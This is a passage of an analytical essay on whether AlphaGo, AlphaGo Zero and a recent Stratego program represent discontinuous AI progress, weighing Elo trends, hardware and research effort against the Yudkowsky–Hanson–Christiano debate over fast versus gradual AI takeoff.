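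AlphaGo Zero, the only version that learned without human games, made the smallest rating gain over the version before it. The earlier versions also used self-play, but most of the break with the trend came before DeepMind relied on it alone. The rating gain understates what was new about AlphaGo Zero, which improved on its predecessors without the human games that had helped them.

The total of 11 years is also uncertain. Christiano subtracted at least two years for better hardware during games, and more because self-play ratings exaggerate gaps between top programs. That left seven to nine years, though his best guess was about ten. If earlier progress had been 230 points a year, the number DeepMind counts for one handicap stone, instead of 200, the total would fall to about nine years even before those corrections. Go is therefore close to AI Impacts' ten-year threshold and far from the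 hundred-year one.

### What Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano disagree about

The Go programs became evidence in a 2008 debate about how AI would transform the world, between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected gradual change, with many inventions building on each other over decades. Yudkowsky thought one system could pull ahead of everyone else very quickly, which he calls "foom".

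In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. He understood Hanson to be arguing that accumulated knowledge and specialised parts from many companies would matter more than a system's basic design. But AlphaGo Zero was stronger than its predecessors, even though it had a simpler design and used none of the Go knowledge that humans had built up over centuries. One laboratory had also pulled far ahead of the rest.

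Yudkowsky was most struck by how quickly Go programs had improved. In about two years, they had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. He had expected such speed mainly from AI systems that improve themselves, but this progress had happened without them. He acknowledged that AlphaGo was not a general AI, and that he would have lost money betting against such fast progress.

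Hanson didn't dispute the Go results. He replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat humans at narrow tasks, such as methods for sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He argued that most real problems require complicated combinations of such tools, so finding another is little evidence that a single system could outgrow the rest of the world across as many tasks as the economy contains. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he might change his mind if shown examples of big, "lumpy" innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance.

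Christiano, who later took over the gradualist side, argued instead that very few people had worked on Go programs, so a well-funded team could find large improvements that others had missed. Chess programs had received more attention and improved steadily. He thinks new technologies often start with jumps while they are small, but jumps become rare once an industry forms and many people compete for each improvement. In his view, AI is already such an industry.

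Yudkowsky answered that people who like smooth graphs can always find some industries that have them. He also suspected that someone had chosen the measure for Go after the fact to make the result look predictable.

### Which record should count?

The suspicion about the measure was mistaken. Christiano had described progress in "stones", the extra pieces that a weaker Go player gets as a handicap, and Yudkowsky objected that Elo was the obvious scale. Christiano explained that each stone was a fixed number of Elo points, and that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky accepted the explanation of the unit.

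His broader objection is harder to answer. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that Yudkowsky's favourite comparisons include Go, while Christiano's include chess. Neither game can show whether AI as a whole will progress more like Go or more like chess. Christiano accepted that AI systems would take over AI research extremely fast if their progress at it resembled AlphaZero's.

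One forecast for Go was made before the event, so it avoids the problem of hindsight. *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which Brundage wrote just before the match against Lee Sedol in March 2016, reports that Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman Go in four years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol one year later than Yamashita had predicted. Other experts had expected a much longer wait, including the designer of Crazy Stone, who thought it would take another decade.

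Yamashita's forecast supports Christiano on when programs would catch up with the best humans, but not on how far ahead they would then get. Only 19 months after AlphaGo Lee, AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points higher. At 200 points a year, that gain would have taken more than seven years.

Another measure of progress is how many games the same system plays well. AlphaZero might look like a jump by this measure, because one method mastered chess, shogi and Go. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* mentions this claim but hadn't investigated it, and asks whether anyone had previously tried to build a single system that plays many games well. If hardly anyone had, fast early progress would be unsurprising. This measure is closer to Hanson's concern with breadth, but three board games are still a tiny part of economic activity.

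### Do results inside a laboratory count?

Progress inside DeepMind may have been smoother than the record of published programs suggests. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* raises the questions of whether Go skill also jumped within the company and how good its second-best design was. If DeepMind tried many designs of increasing strength and published only the best, that choice would explain part of the jump.

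There is some evidence of intermediate steps. Brundage describes tests of the first AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, with ratings from around 2,200 to well over 3,000. AlphaGo Zero's rating also rose smoothly within its training run. But both results come from designs that already worked, so they don't show how DeepMind's earlier attempts performed.

Including results from inside the laboratory makes progress look smoother but no slower. AlphaGo Zero gained its last 3,200 Elo points within a 40-day training run, and the same gain would have taken 16 years at the earlier rate. People who want warning of a new capability may care more about how short the run was than about whether it contained a jump.

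### Should effort and compute stay fixed?

A program can break the trend because its method is better or because its makers spent much more. Brundage argues that spending explains much of the first AlphaGo's lead. The smallest version used one GPU and was only slightly stronger than existing programs such as Crazy Stone. The largest used 280 GPUs and 1,920 CPUs, more than any earlier Go program he knew of. AlphaGo's team had 15 to 20 people, while Facebook's team on a rival program had one or two.

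Ratings in the hardware tests spanned more than 800 Elo points, which is over four years of the earlier trend and more than AlphaGo Fan's 2.8-year lead over it. Subtracting the full range would overcorrect for hardware, because ordinary growth in computing power had already contributed to the earlier gain of 200 points a year. But AlphaGo Fan probably would not have been ahead of the trend on the hardware its rivals used.

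AlphaGo Zero is harder to explain this way. Yudkowsky notes that it played on only four of Google's specialised chips. Those chips were not generally available, and training the program took far more computing power than running it in games. But Christiano still thought it was years ahead after allowing for the better hardware it used in games.

Adjusting for effort doesn't settle the wider argument either. If a large team with a lot of computing power explains the jump, Christiano can say that the method was less of a surprise. Yudkowsky can reply that sudden progress can happen when a rich laboratory enters a neglected field. They disagree about whether any important part of AI is still as neglected as Go was. AI Impacts gives a reason to expect few such areas. When an improvement would be very valuable, people keep investing in it until the cost approaches the gain. Computer Go had little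 commercial value, so the incentive to invest in it was weak.

### Stratego: a jump on a small budget

Stratego, a board wargame in which players can't see how strong the opponent's pieces are, is a more recent test of the spending explanation. DeepMind's DeepNash, from 2022, learned it by self-play and used no search during games. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) write in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* that earlier efforts had failed to reach the level of top humans, despite budgets that could run to millions of dollars. They report a "vastly superhuman" program that cost a few thousand dollars.

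They call this a step change in both performance and cost. If the cost fell from $1 million to $3,000, for example, it fell by a factor of more than 300 while the program got stronger, which a larger training budget can't explain. But the figure excludes the researchers' time and whatever they learned from earlier projects. Few groups work on Stratego, so the case still fits Christiano's view that jumps happen on neglected problems.

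The result can't be converted into years of progress, the unit AI Impacts uses. That calculation needs at least two earlier results on the same scale to establish a trend. This result only compares one old program with one new one, so we can't calculate a yearly rate or judge whether the improvement came early.

Sokota and colleagues credit new methods for both self-play training and search during games, so the improvement can't all be attributed to self-play. AlphaGo Zero shows how much search can contribute. Without search, its final rating was 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan's and 1,070 points above that of the best program of 2012. Five years of the old trend would have added almost exactly the same number of points. The older programs used search too, so this comparison doesn't mean that self-play added nothing.

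Separating the effects of training and search in Stratego would require playing the new network without search against DeepNash. Both programs would then rely on what they had learned in training, so a clear win for the new one would show that better training accounts for much of the progress. Matches between the new program with and without search would show how much search adds. The two effects may not be additive, because a search that works well with a strong network might be of little use to a weak one.
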